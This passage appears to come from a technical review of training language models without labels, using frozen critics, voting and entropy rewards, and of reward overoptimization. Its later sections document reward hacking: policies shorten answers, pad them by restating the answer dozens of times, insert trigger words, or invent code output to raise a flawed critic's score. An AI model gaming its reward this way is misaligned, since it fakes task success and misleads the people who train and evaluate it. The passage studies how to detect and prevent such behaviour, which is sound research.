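| Qwen3-14B | 42.3 → 65.8 | 37.1 → 44.6 | 24.9 → 29.3 | 38.1 → 38.8 | 24.2 → 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 → 42.7 | 25.4 → 40.8 | 15.6 → 20.0 | 21.9 → 24.2 | 15.0 → 18.7 |
| OLMO3-7B | 33.0 → 51.1 | 26.3 → 37.0 | 17.6 → 24.5 | 26.7 → 30.1 | 18.9 → 23.5 |

Each model gained an average of about 12 points on the three sets it trained on. On the two held-out sets, the average gains were 1.2 points for Qwen3-14B, 3.0 for Qwen3-8B and 4.0 for OLMO3-7B. The held-out gains are the right measure of whether the models became better at maths in general.

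The larger figures are still useful to someone who wants answers to a particular set of hard questions. But the natural comparison is then with other ways of using computation on the same questions, such as sampling many solutions and letting the critic choose one. Zhang and colleagues' main results don't include that comparison. Before TEMPO, Qwen3-14B solved 69.1 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts (its pass@8), so a perfect judge choosing among those attempts would have reached 69.1 per cent without any training. After TEMPO, pass@8 was 73.3 per cent, so most of the rise from 42.3 to 65.8 per cent came from reliably solving problems that the model had previously solved only some of the time.

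AIME 2024 may also be an unusually favourable test. Its answers had been public for about a year when Qwen3 was released, so the model's pretraining data could have included some of them, and training with rewards could then have made the model more likely to recall them. This could not have happened with AIME 2026, which took place after Qwen3's release.

Zhang and colleagues also compared TEMPO with further supervised training. They took an OLMO3 model that had stopped improving after 192 steps of PPO and trained it for about 200 more steps with either PPO or TEMPO. More PPO on the old labelled problems added almost nothing, while TEMPO added over 15 points. This shows that training on the test questions helps even without their answers, but not how good the critic's rewards are, because the PPO run used different questions. Running PPO on the same questions with the true answers would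 show how much the critic's mistakes reduce the gain.

### Majority voting and entropy

Two rival methods also train on unlabelled questions but need no critic. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Attempts that give this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

EMPO, an entropy method, groups the attempts by meaning and rewards each one with the fraction of all attempts that fall in its group. This lowers the policy's semantic entropy, which measures how widely its answers are spread over different meanings.

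In the original version of the counting problem, five of the eight solutions ended in 400, two ended in 301 and one didn't reach an answer. TTRL would give a reward of 1 to the five that ended in 400 and 0 to the others. EMPO would give 5/8 to each solution that ended in 400, 2/8 to each that ended in 301 and 1/8 to the one without an answer, if it counts as its own group.

*Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu et al., 2025) tries to reduce the risk of rewarding a common wrong answer by weighting the votes. It measures the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position, and a solution's vote counts for more if this gap stays steady. The weights still come from the policy's own confidence, so they don't help when the policy is confident in a wrong answer.

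Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting models with TTRL and EMPO. The results for Qwen3-14B are below, with accuracy first and pass@8 second.

| Test set | Before | TTRL | EMPO | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.3 / 69.1 | 53.1 / 56.7 | 55.6 / 59.7 | 65.8 / 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 / 59.0 | 40.8 / 45.8 | 44.6 / 46.7 | 44.6 / 60.0 |
| Beyond AIME | 24.9 / 50.0 | 25.5 / 29.4 | 27.6 / 31.4 | 29.3 / 46.3 |
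| AIME 2026 (held out) | 38.1 / 70.0 | 31.7 / 43.0 | 28.3 / 49.5 | 38.8 / 70.0 |
| OlymMath (held out) | 24.2 / 51.6 | 18.3 / 31.7 | 17.7 / 31.9 | 25.8 / 50.2 |

Voting and entropy both raised accuracy on the questions used for training, and EMPO matched TEMPO on AIME 2025. But both methods lowered pass@8 almost to the level of accuracy, so further attempts rarely solved anything new. On the held-out sets, both left the model 5.9 to 9.8 points worse than before. TEMPO lowered pass@8 by 3.7 points on Beyond AIME but kept it roughly level or raised it elsewhere.

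This comparison favours TEMPO in one respect, because its critic keeps learning from labelled problems throughout training, while the other two methods use no labels at that stage. A fairer baseline would alternate voting on the new questions with supervised training on the old ones. The published results also contain at least one error. They list Qwen3-8B trained with EMPO at 32.3 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024 but only 26.7 per cent for pass@8, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts can't be lower than the chance of success in one.

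The critic's advantage is less consistent outside maths. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with logic puzzles and general reasoning questions, holding out GPQA-Diamond for testing. OLMO3-7B's score rose from 21.9 per cent to 32.4 with TEMPO, which uses the critic, and to 28.5 with TTRL, which uses voting. But Qwen3-8B improved more with TTRL, rising from 32.2 per cent to 41.1, compared with 37.2 with TEMPO. Its pass@8 was also higher with TTRL.

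### Why rewarding agreement stops working

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain mathematically why such methods stall. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the probability that the policy gives its majority answer. Suppose that training maximizes the voting reward minus a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy. The best policy then has

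p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, a policy that gives this answer 60 per cent of the time would give it 80 per cent of the time after one full round, 92 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three. Real training takes only a small step in this direction each time, but if the majority answer never changes, the policy still ends up giving only that answer. He et al. call this process sharpening and extend the analysis to other rewards based on the model's own confidence.

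He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with majority voting, and at first it matched or beat the same model trained with true labels. Later the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five rewards of this kind and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, but performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable setting they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. In a separate test, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding the attempts to which it assigned the highest probability. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of an answer the model already favored, whether it was right or wrong.

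Sharpening can't explain all of the improvement, though. He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 attempts was right 50.8 per cent of the time, while after training, single attempts were right 68.1 per cent of the time. If the majority answer to each problem had stayed the same, the trained model could not have done better than the original vote. It must have switched from a wrong majority answer to the right one on about five problems, probably because what it learned on some problems helped with others.

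The size of the training set also matters. With 32 or 128 problems, training with voting remained stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more the policy learned to raise its reward at the expense of accuracy. Small sets moved the policy less from its starting point. Even when He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, training on these wrong answers improved its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

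If rewards that are nearly all wrong can raise a benchmark score, then a small gain like RFPO's 1.1 points doesn't by itself show that the policy learned anything from the critic's ranking. A run with random rewards would help settle this. But RFPO's starting policy had already been trained for a long time, so it probably had fewer easy gains left than the base model He and colleagues used. This difference in prior training may also explain why voting on a small set of test questions improved results on other problems in He and colleagues' experiments but worsened them in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

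A critic trained on marked solutions can score a rare answer above a common one, so it isn't limited to sharpening. How much this helps depends on how often the critic is right when it disagrees with the majority answer, which none of these studies measured.

### Agents that operate a phone

The gains are clearer for agents. Bai and colleagues tested Digi-Q on two sets of 96 Android tasks, one general and one for web shopping. They compared it with several methods, including Auto-UI, the agent that had collected the stored data; an agent that imitated only the successful sessions in that data; and DigiRL, an earlier method whose critic estimates only V. They ran each offline method three times, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

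| Agent | General tasks completed (%) | Shopping tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-UI (starting agent) | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| Imitation of successful sessions | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 43.8 ± 1.7 |
| DigiRL, stored data only | 59.0 ± 4.7 | 47.6 ± 4.2 |
| Digi-Q, stored data only | 71.2 ± 2.1 | 58.0 ± 2.1 |
| DigiRL, with live practice | 74.5 ± 2.6 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Digi-Q beat the offline version of DigiRL by 12.2 and 10.4 points in the two groups, an average relative improvement of 21.2 per cent. Both differences are nearly four times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. Digi-Q also roughly matched the version of DigiRL that practised on live devices, and a critic is supposed to make such practice unnecessary. But imitating the successful sessions, which needs no critic, accounts for more than half of the improvement over Auto-UI in both groups.

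*VEM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a similar agent with a frozen critic called a Value Environment Model. GPT-4o first labelled each of about 9,600 stored actions as helpful or unhelpful for the task, and a vision-language model learned to predict these labels. The policy then proposed commands for stored screens without carrying them out, the frozen critic scored them, and PPO made the high-scoring ones more likely.

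The critic was not very accurate. On general tasks, it agreed with GPT-4o's labels 71 per cent of the time, but 72 per cent of the test actions were helpful, so calling every action helpful would have been slightly more accurate. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled 78 per cent of the helpful actions and nearly half of the unhelpful ones as helpful. On shopping tasks, its accuracy was 75 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for calling every action helpful.

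Even so, the agent improved on a live Android system, completing 42.4 per cent of the general tasks, up from 28.8 before training, and 14.3 per cent of the shopping tasks, up from 2.9. The best rival methods completed 39.0 and 14.3 per cent. These percentages would fit totals of 59 general and 35 shopping tasks, in which case the agent's lead would be two general tasks and no shopping tasks. GPT-4o also judged the live tests, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge.

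In a second test, an agent had to match a person's recorded actions all the way through a task. VEM's agent succeeded on 28.0 per cent of the general tasks. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a 21.7 per cent relative improvement over the strongest rival, but that is the improvement over DigiRL, which scored 23.0 per cent. SeeClick scored 26.0 per cent in the same table, and the relative improvement over it is 7.7 per cent.

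Results from the two Android studies can't be compared directly because the studies used different tasks and judges. DigiRL with live practice completed 74.5 per cent of general tasks in Bai and colleagues' tests and 39.0 per cent in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

### Chat

DVPO trains a critic on preference data and then freezes it. Huang and colleagues tested this method on three chat benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a language model grades answers from 0 to 10. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares each answer with one from another system, and the score is the percentage of wins. All three benchmarks measure how highly a language model rates an answer, which is weak evidence of whether the answer's reasoning is correct.

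DVPO scored highest on all three benchmarks with each of the four models tested, but its lead varied a lot. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, DVPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 20.6 to 39.2, while PPO reached 36.3. On AlpacaEval 2, DVPO raised the score from 34.4 to 42.6, compared with 35.0 for PPO and 40.3 for DPO, the strongest rival on that benchmark. Starting from the base version of Llama 3 8B, after some supervised training, DVPO scored 11.8 on Arena-Hard and PPO scored 11.7. On MT-Bench, DVPO scored 5.01 and PPO scored 4.98. Gaps that small could easily be noise, and the results tables give only one score per method. DVPO's first place in all 12 comparisons is less likely to be due to chance, although the comparisons aren't independent, since each trained model took all three tests.

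The PPO runs learned from a reward model instead of people's direct judgements, so they also trained without ground truth. The comparison is therefore between two learned measures of quality, and it doesn't show how much DVPO loses by training without real labels. Huang and colleagues report that DVPO used 30 to 40 per cent less GPU memory and 30 to 45 per cent less training time. As with RFPO, the main reason is that only the policy's weights change during training.

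## Why can a higher critic score fail to mean a better answer?

Training a policy on a critic's score nearly always raises the score, but how much of the rise reflects better answers depends on the critic's errors. Some errors are random, and part of the rise comes from them rather than from better answers. Others are tied to a feature of the text, such as its length, and training can make that feature more common. The most dangerous errors occur on text unlike the critic's training data, because the score there can be almost anything and training favours whatever the critic overrates.

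### Choosing the luckiest attempt

Suppose the quality of eight attempts at a problem is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic's score for each attempt is its quality plus a random error with the same distribution. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of eight normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 2.0 on average. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average. The top-scoring attempt is therefore only about 1.0 better than the average attempt, and the rest of its score comes from error.

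A perfect critic would have picked an attempt 1.42 better than average, so this critic achieves 71 per cent of the possible gain. That share equals the correlation between score and quality, and it stays the same however many attempts there are. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) confirms this with a simulation of 4,096 attempts, in which a critic with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2 per cent of a perfect critic's gain. But the gap between score and quality grows with the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the winner in the example scores about 3.5 but is only about 1.8 better than average.

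Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, with score and quality both measured from their averages:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality. This kind of luck makes the score exaggerate the improvement, but it never makes the chosen attempt worse than average.

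Rare, very large errors are different because they can make a larger search give a worse result. Suppose the critic also adds 20 points to one attempt in a thousand, at random. The best-scoring of 100 attempts is still about 1.6 better than average, because the 100 seldom include an attempt that got the extra points. The best-scoring of 1,000 is only about 1.0 better, because it usually is one of those attempts, and their quality is close to average.

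When the reward is 1 or 0, two error rates describe the critic: f⁺, the share of wrong attempts it accepts, and f⁻, the share of correct attempts it rejects. A correct attempt gets an average reward of 1 − f⁻ and a wrong one gets f⁺. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, explain that random errors scale the learning signal by the difference:

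J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻

In the earlier group of eight attempts, a threshold of 0.5215 accepted all three correct attempts and one of the five wrong ones, so J was 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If such errors were random, training would push the model in the right direction at 80 per cent of full strength. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

Policies often tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model on unit test results that they had corrupted at random. Its best score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5 per cent and 0.869 with both at 30 per cent. With both at 50 per cent, where J is 0, the best score was 0.781, which presumably reflects what the model could already do. But some models tolerate less error than others. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0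 per cent on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on only 30 per cent, although J was still 0.4.

A frozen critic always gives the same text the same score, so its errors are random only in the sense that the policy can't learn what causes them. An accidental error on one solution matters little if the problem rarely comes up again. But when training repeats a small set of problems many times, the policy has more chances to settle on a solution that the critic happens to overrate.

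### When the error follows a pattern

A critic learns features that correlate with success in its training data, including ones that don't cause it. Li and colleagues found that their frozen critic scored longer solutions lower, even when the problem and the outcome were the same, with a correlation of −0.43 across 16,384 attempts. Longer solutions were more often wrong, which justified somewhat lower scores on average, but not lower scores for the same outcome on the same problem. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing less, without getting more answers right.

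A bias like this does limited harm if the critic ranks attempts only once, because the policy stays the same and the winner is something it would have written anyway. Repeated training compounds the bias. Suppose that a fifth of attempts have a confident layout unrelated to correctness, and that the critic adds 0.1 to their scores. With exponential weights at a temperature of 0.2, each full round of training multiplies the odds of the layout by e^(0.1/0.2), or about 1.65. The layout's share rises from 20 per cent to 29 after one round, 75 after five and 97 after ten.

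In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that superficial features spread because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Some stop affecting the ranking once every attempt has them, as when the confident layout adds the same 0.1 to every score. A bonus for brevity keeps favoring shorter attempts until there is almost no reasoning left to cut.

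Whether the spread of a feature lowers accuracy depends on what comes with it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one known fault at a time to an accurate grading program and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on the resulting rewards.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
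|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, once the policy has dropped the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound reasoning. Soon nearly every attempt got a reward of 1, which left no differences to learn from. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for a correct verifier.

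Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, based on the true marks, of the attempts that contain a given feature. In the group of eight attempts at the counting problem, each correct attempt had an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. A phrase that appears in two correct attempts and one wrong one therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.60, and rewarding it also rewards some good reasoning. If a phrase appears only in wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −0.77, and rewarding it trains the policy to give wrong answers.

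The outcome also depends on how common the feature is at the start. Features with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common, but rare ones usually disappeared because the correctly marked attempts trained the policy away from them before they could spread. Rare features with a positive conditional advantage could become more common along with correct answers and later cause a stall.

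Wrongly rejecting correct answers was much less harmful than wrongly accepting incorrect ones. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as before. A model that learns to avoid an unfair penalty still has to solve the problem to earn a reward, whereas a verifier that accepts wrong answers lets the model earn one without solving it.

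### Text the critic has never seen

A critic's errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar text, and choosing the highest score favours large overestimates. Suppose 16 attempts are equally good. Eight resemble the critic's training data, and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.05. The other eight are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors average zero in both groups. On average, the highest-scoring familiar attempt is overrated by about 0.07 and the highest-scoring unfamiliar one by about 0.43, so the attempt with the highest score overall is almost always unfamiliar. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that even unbiased errors turn into overestimates when an algorithm takes a maximum, and that the effect is stronger where data are scarce.

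Researchers first studied this problem closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded actions and can't try new ones. In one experiment in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018), two agents learned to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot at the same time, using the same algorithm and the same data. One agent controlled the robot and produced the data, while the other learned only from the recordings. The second agent did much worse in every trial.

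In another experiment, an agent learned from a million recorded steps by a trained expert. Its critic was trained only on the expert's actions and overrated some others, so the agent soon chose those, even though it could have done well by copying the expert. The critic's value estimates rose without limit, and the agent failed to learn the task. Fujimoto and colleagues call such misjudged values for unseen actions extrapolation error.

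The estimates could run away because the critic used temporal-difference learning, and the next action in its training targets could be one that never appears in the data. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how the error builds up. If ζₖ is the total error after k rounds of training and δₖ is the new error made in that round, then

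ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

Each round of training can pass the critic's worst error at the next state into its estimate for the current one, reduced only by the discount factor γ. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on expert recordings of a simulated running robot. The agent's actual returns were negative, but its critic predicted very large positive ones, and adding more recordings did not fix this. Ordinary overfitting should shrink with more data, so they concluded that the problem had a different cause.

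Li and colleagues' frozen critic avoids this build-up because it was trained on final marks, while Digi-Q's temporal-difference critic is more exposed to it. But in both methods the policy moves towards whatever the critic overrates. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a policy that can produce unfamiliar actions with wrongly high values will learn to produce them.

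A language model can't follow the slope of the critic's estimate to an overrated text, as many robot-control algorithms do with actions. It has to write one by chance before training can reinforce it, which slows the problem down. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a feature's initial frequency matters. But even an uncommon feature will turn up many times over thousands of attempts.

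### Why an outside reward corrects a wrong critic

A critic can also overrate unfamiliar text in ordinary PPO, but the verifier's marks correct the mistake. When the critic supplied the reward, the wrong attempt at the counting problem scored 0.84, so its advantage at the first token was 0.84 − 0.50 = +0.34. With a verifier's mark of 0, the advantage is 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, so training makes the attempt less likely. PPO also trains the critic on that mark, which lowers its estimate for similar solutions.

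Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation may be useful when an agent can test its actions. The agent tries an action because the critic overrates it, and the real result improves the critic's estimate. With a fixed dataset, this correction never happens.

Label-free training has this difficulty too. The policy writes new attempts at every step, but they can't correct the critic's errors unless something other than the critic scores them. In this respect the method resembles offline learning.

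The correction works only if the outside reward is tied to the truth. Verifiers with an answer key also make mistakes, but they mostly reject correct answers, which is less harmful than accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based maths checkers accept an answer, it is correct at least 99 per cent of the time, but that they reject between 7 and 14 per cent of correct answers on average. If the outside reward is itself a learned model, PPO only trains the critic to match that model, including its mistakes.

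### The law of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues studied this last case, measuring how far a policy can be optimized before a rising score stops helping. They needed a true reward that they could measure cheaply, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise.

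They measured the distance the policy had moved as d = √KL, where KL is the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, where the proxy picks one of n responses, the gain in gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning with PPO, it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

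Gao and colleagues connect α and β to the mechanisms above. Luck alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's score, which affects α, but it couldn't make the gold score fall, at least with normally distributed errors. They attribute the fall, and most of β, to responses outside the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they remained useful for longer. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

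The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to n = 60,000, which was a demanding test. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

The two distances also aren't comparable, because a given distance meant much less optimization with PPO than with best-of-n. Best-of-n always samples from the original policy, so its KL divergence grows slowly, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for eight responses and only 10 for 60,000. With PPO, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

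### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula predicted how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

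Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the limit depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, a policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, which caps the gain at σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

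√min(log M, K)

More data raises the second limit, but very slowly. Ignoring p and the constants, doubling that limit requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula also suggests limiting optimization so that K grows in proportion to log M, because the data provides no information to guide further movement.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence that the peak gain grows very slowly is stronger than the evidence that it grows as √log M. The researchers tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, but they didn't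 train a policy.

Their theory also doesn't explain the most worrying part of the older curves, the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. It assumes an ideal proxy that always gives the average true reward implied by the data. Optimizing such a proxy further can stop raising the expected true reward, but it can't lower it. The decline must therefore come from flaws in how real networks generalize, which the number of comparisons doesn't capture.

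Studies of faulty verifiers give a stronger reason to doubt that one smooth curve can predict when training will fail. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one with a verifier that accepted errors on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the policy steadily in one direction. Training with the critic that has the lower initial error rate can therefore give worse results.

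The two sets of results may be compatible. Gao and colleagues studied flaws that arose naturally in trained networks, where many small flaws could add up to a smooth decline, while Egashira and colleagues inserted a single large flaw by hand. Gupta and Joshi point out that no theory yet covers errors that a policy can learn to exploit, and that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. As a rough guide, they cite a study of language-model judges in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate left the policy worse than when it started, while those that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Li and colleagues' reward agreed with the verifier on 93.4 per cent of the attempts used to calibrate it, all of which came from the policy before label-free training began.

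## What have policies learned to do when they exploit a critic?

The 93.4 per cent agreement was for a reward that was corrected for length and then converted to a 1 or a 0 by a threshold. Li and colleagues also trained policies without one or both of these safeguards. In those runs, the reward no longer tracked the policy's accuracy, and the policy learned different behaviours depending on which safeguard was missing.

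### Shorter responses

In the simplest run, the reward was the critic's raw score at the last token. Within 100 steps, the policy's responses became 73 per cent shorter. Li and colleagues describe the policy as having stopped reasoning. Its accuracy on competition problems had fallen by 17 points at step 100 and by 32 points at step 230. The critic's average score exceeded the true success rate by 0.19 at the start of the run and by 0.70 at the end.

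The critic's bias against long solutions explains the direction of the change. Among correct solutions in a later sample, the average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that stayed under the token limit. Among wrong solutions it fell from 0.37 to 0.17, so the shortest wrong solutions scored about 0.2 higher than the longest.

But the bias doesn't explain the size of the gap. If every response had been short and wrong, and had scored 0.37 like the short wrong solutions in the sample, the average score would have been 0.37 above the success rate. The actual gap was 0.70, so the critic rated the new responses much higher than the ones in the sample. This comparison is rough, because the raw-score run used an earlier policy and critic than the sample did, but it suggests that the bias first moved the policy towards shorter responses, and that this shortening then led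 to text unlike anything in the critic's training data, on which the critic made far larger errors.

Li and colleagues' final frozen critic failed in the same way as the older one. When they used its raw score as the reward, responses became 35 per cent shorter in 87 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2026 ended at 17.1 per cent, below the starting policy's 21.2. In four other raw-score runs, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its next-token choices are, either collapsed or drifted upwards. The smaller batches used in those four runs may be part of the reason.

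Adding only a threshold helped, but not enough. In one run, an attempt got a reward of 1 if its raw score was above 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Responses became 20 per cent shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. A threshold removes the incentive to push a score from 0.8 to 0.9, but a policy can still gain reward by shortening a solution that scores 0.55 until it passes.

### Longer responses

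Li and colleagues then kept the length correction and dropped the threshold. At full strength, the correction lowered the scores of the shortest attempts by about 0.11 and raised those of the longest by about 0.13. Two runs held the correction constant beyond a certain length. To compare the runs, Li and colleagues measured how much the correction varied among attempts at the same problem, as a share of the average score gap between right and wrong attempts. The table includes the run with no correction. Accuracy is the percentage of correct attempts at AIME 2026 problems.

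| Strength of the correction | Steps | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Attempts hitting the limit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8 | 17.1 | 5% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2 | 22.1 | 23% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4 | 19.6 | 26% |
| 56% (full) | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2 | 16.2 | 97% |

Responses became longer as the correction got stronger. The reward was higher for shorter responses without the correction and for longer ones with the full correction. The policy learned to produce whichever length was rewarded, although neither shortening nor lengthening an answer makes it more likely to be right.

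The fully corrected run produced both the best policy in the study and one of the worst. It peaked at 29.2 per cent, or 70 correct attempts out of 240, compared with 25.0 per cent, or 60 correct attempts, for the PPO run with a verifier. A run's best test is partly luck, so Li and colleagues estimated how far the best of that many noisy tests would exceed the average and subtracted that amount from the peak. That left 25.7 per cent for the fully corrected run and between 21.4 and 22.7 per cent for the runs with both safeguards. A further run with the same reward but group-relative advantages reached 28.3 per cent and ended at 15.8, so both the gain and the loss look real.

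It is harder to say what the policy had learned at its peak. Li and colleagues point out that the correction changed length and accuracy together, so these runs can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of a more informative reward. The peak may show what is lost when the reward is only 1 or 0 and the size of the critic's score is discarded. Keeping the gain would require stopping training at the right moment.

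### An answer stated 68 times

The fully corrected run's average accuracy on the two competition sets peaked at step 110. To find out what went wrong afterward, Li and colleagues inspected 256 training attempts at each of several points in the run.

| | Step 1 | Step 110 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times an attempt states its answer | 1.8 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Boxed answers per attempt | 1.6 | 1.8 | 34.9 |
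| Attempts that never close their reasoning section | 25% | 36% | 91% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,812 | 4,556 | 5,107 |
| Correct attempts at training problems | 43.0% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Average score minus success rate | −0.037 | −0.060 | +0.049 |
| Entropy | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.312 |

On the counting problem, an attempt from step 250 might work out that the answer is 400 and then keep restating it in slightly different words until it hits the token limit. Only about 1 per cent of the text repeated earlier text exactly, so a filter for copied passages would have caught almost nothing.

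The policy did not exploit the answer checker. Li and colleagues checked whether it was boxing many different answers so that one would match. Counting only the last boxed answer changed accuracy on the training problems by at most 5.1 points, with no trend over time.

A likelier explanation is that restating the answer satisfied two parts of the reward. The correction favoured long attempts, while the critic gave low scores to most attempts that reached the length limit. An attempt that states its answer early and repeats it up to the limit gets the length bonus and still has the answer near the last token, where the critic's score counts. If this is right, the policy was exploiting the correction at least as much as the critic. The critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout the 257 steps.

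### Which warning signs worked?

In the raw-score run, the gap between score and success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70, so it would have been a good warning sign. In the fully corrected run, the gap was useless as a warning sign because the average score stayed close to the success rate while competition accuracy fell by almost half from its peak. Entropy hardly changed either. Accuracy on the training problems was higher at step 250 than at the start. It had fallen about three points since step 110, but that is within the sampling error for 256 attempts.

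Across checkpoints, the number of restatements correlated much more strongly with average competition accuracy (−0.87) than response length did (−0.51). In the run with a correction of 16 per cent, which ended close to where it began, restatements rose only from 1.9 to 2.6 per attempt.

Unlike measuring the success rate, counting restatements also doesn't require an answer key. Without labels, the available signs of exploitation are text length, the policy's entropy, the share of unfinished attempts, and counts of particular habits.

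Restatement is not a general warning sign, though. Li and colleagues identified it after the fact in a single run, and a policy with a different habit would need a different count. Counting restatements would probably have missed the problem in the raw-score run, where responses shrank. The right cut-off is also unclear, because restatements had already more than doubled by step 110, when the policy was at its best. The share of unfinished attempts has the same drawback. It had gone from about a third to 64 per cent by step 80, when accuracy was still rising. Li and colleagues leave designing a stopping rule to future work.

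Only the competition tests showed a decline in every run that went wrong. Scoring them requires correct answers, but preparing answers for a few dozen problems takes far less work than for the whole training set, so in practice these tests may be the best available way to detect a failing run.

### Better inside the limit, worse outside it

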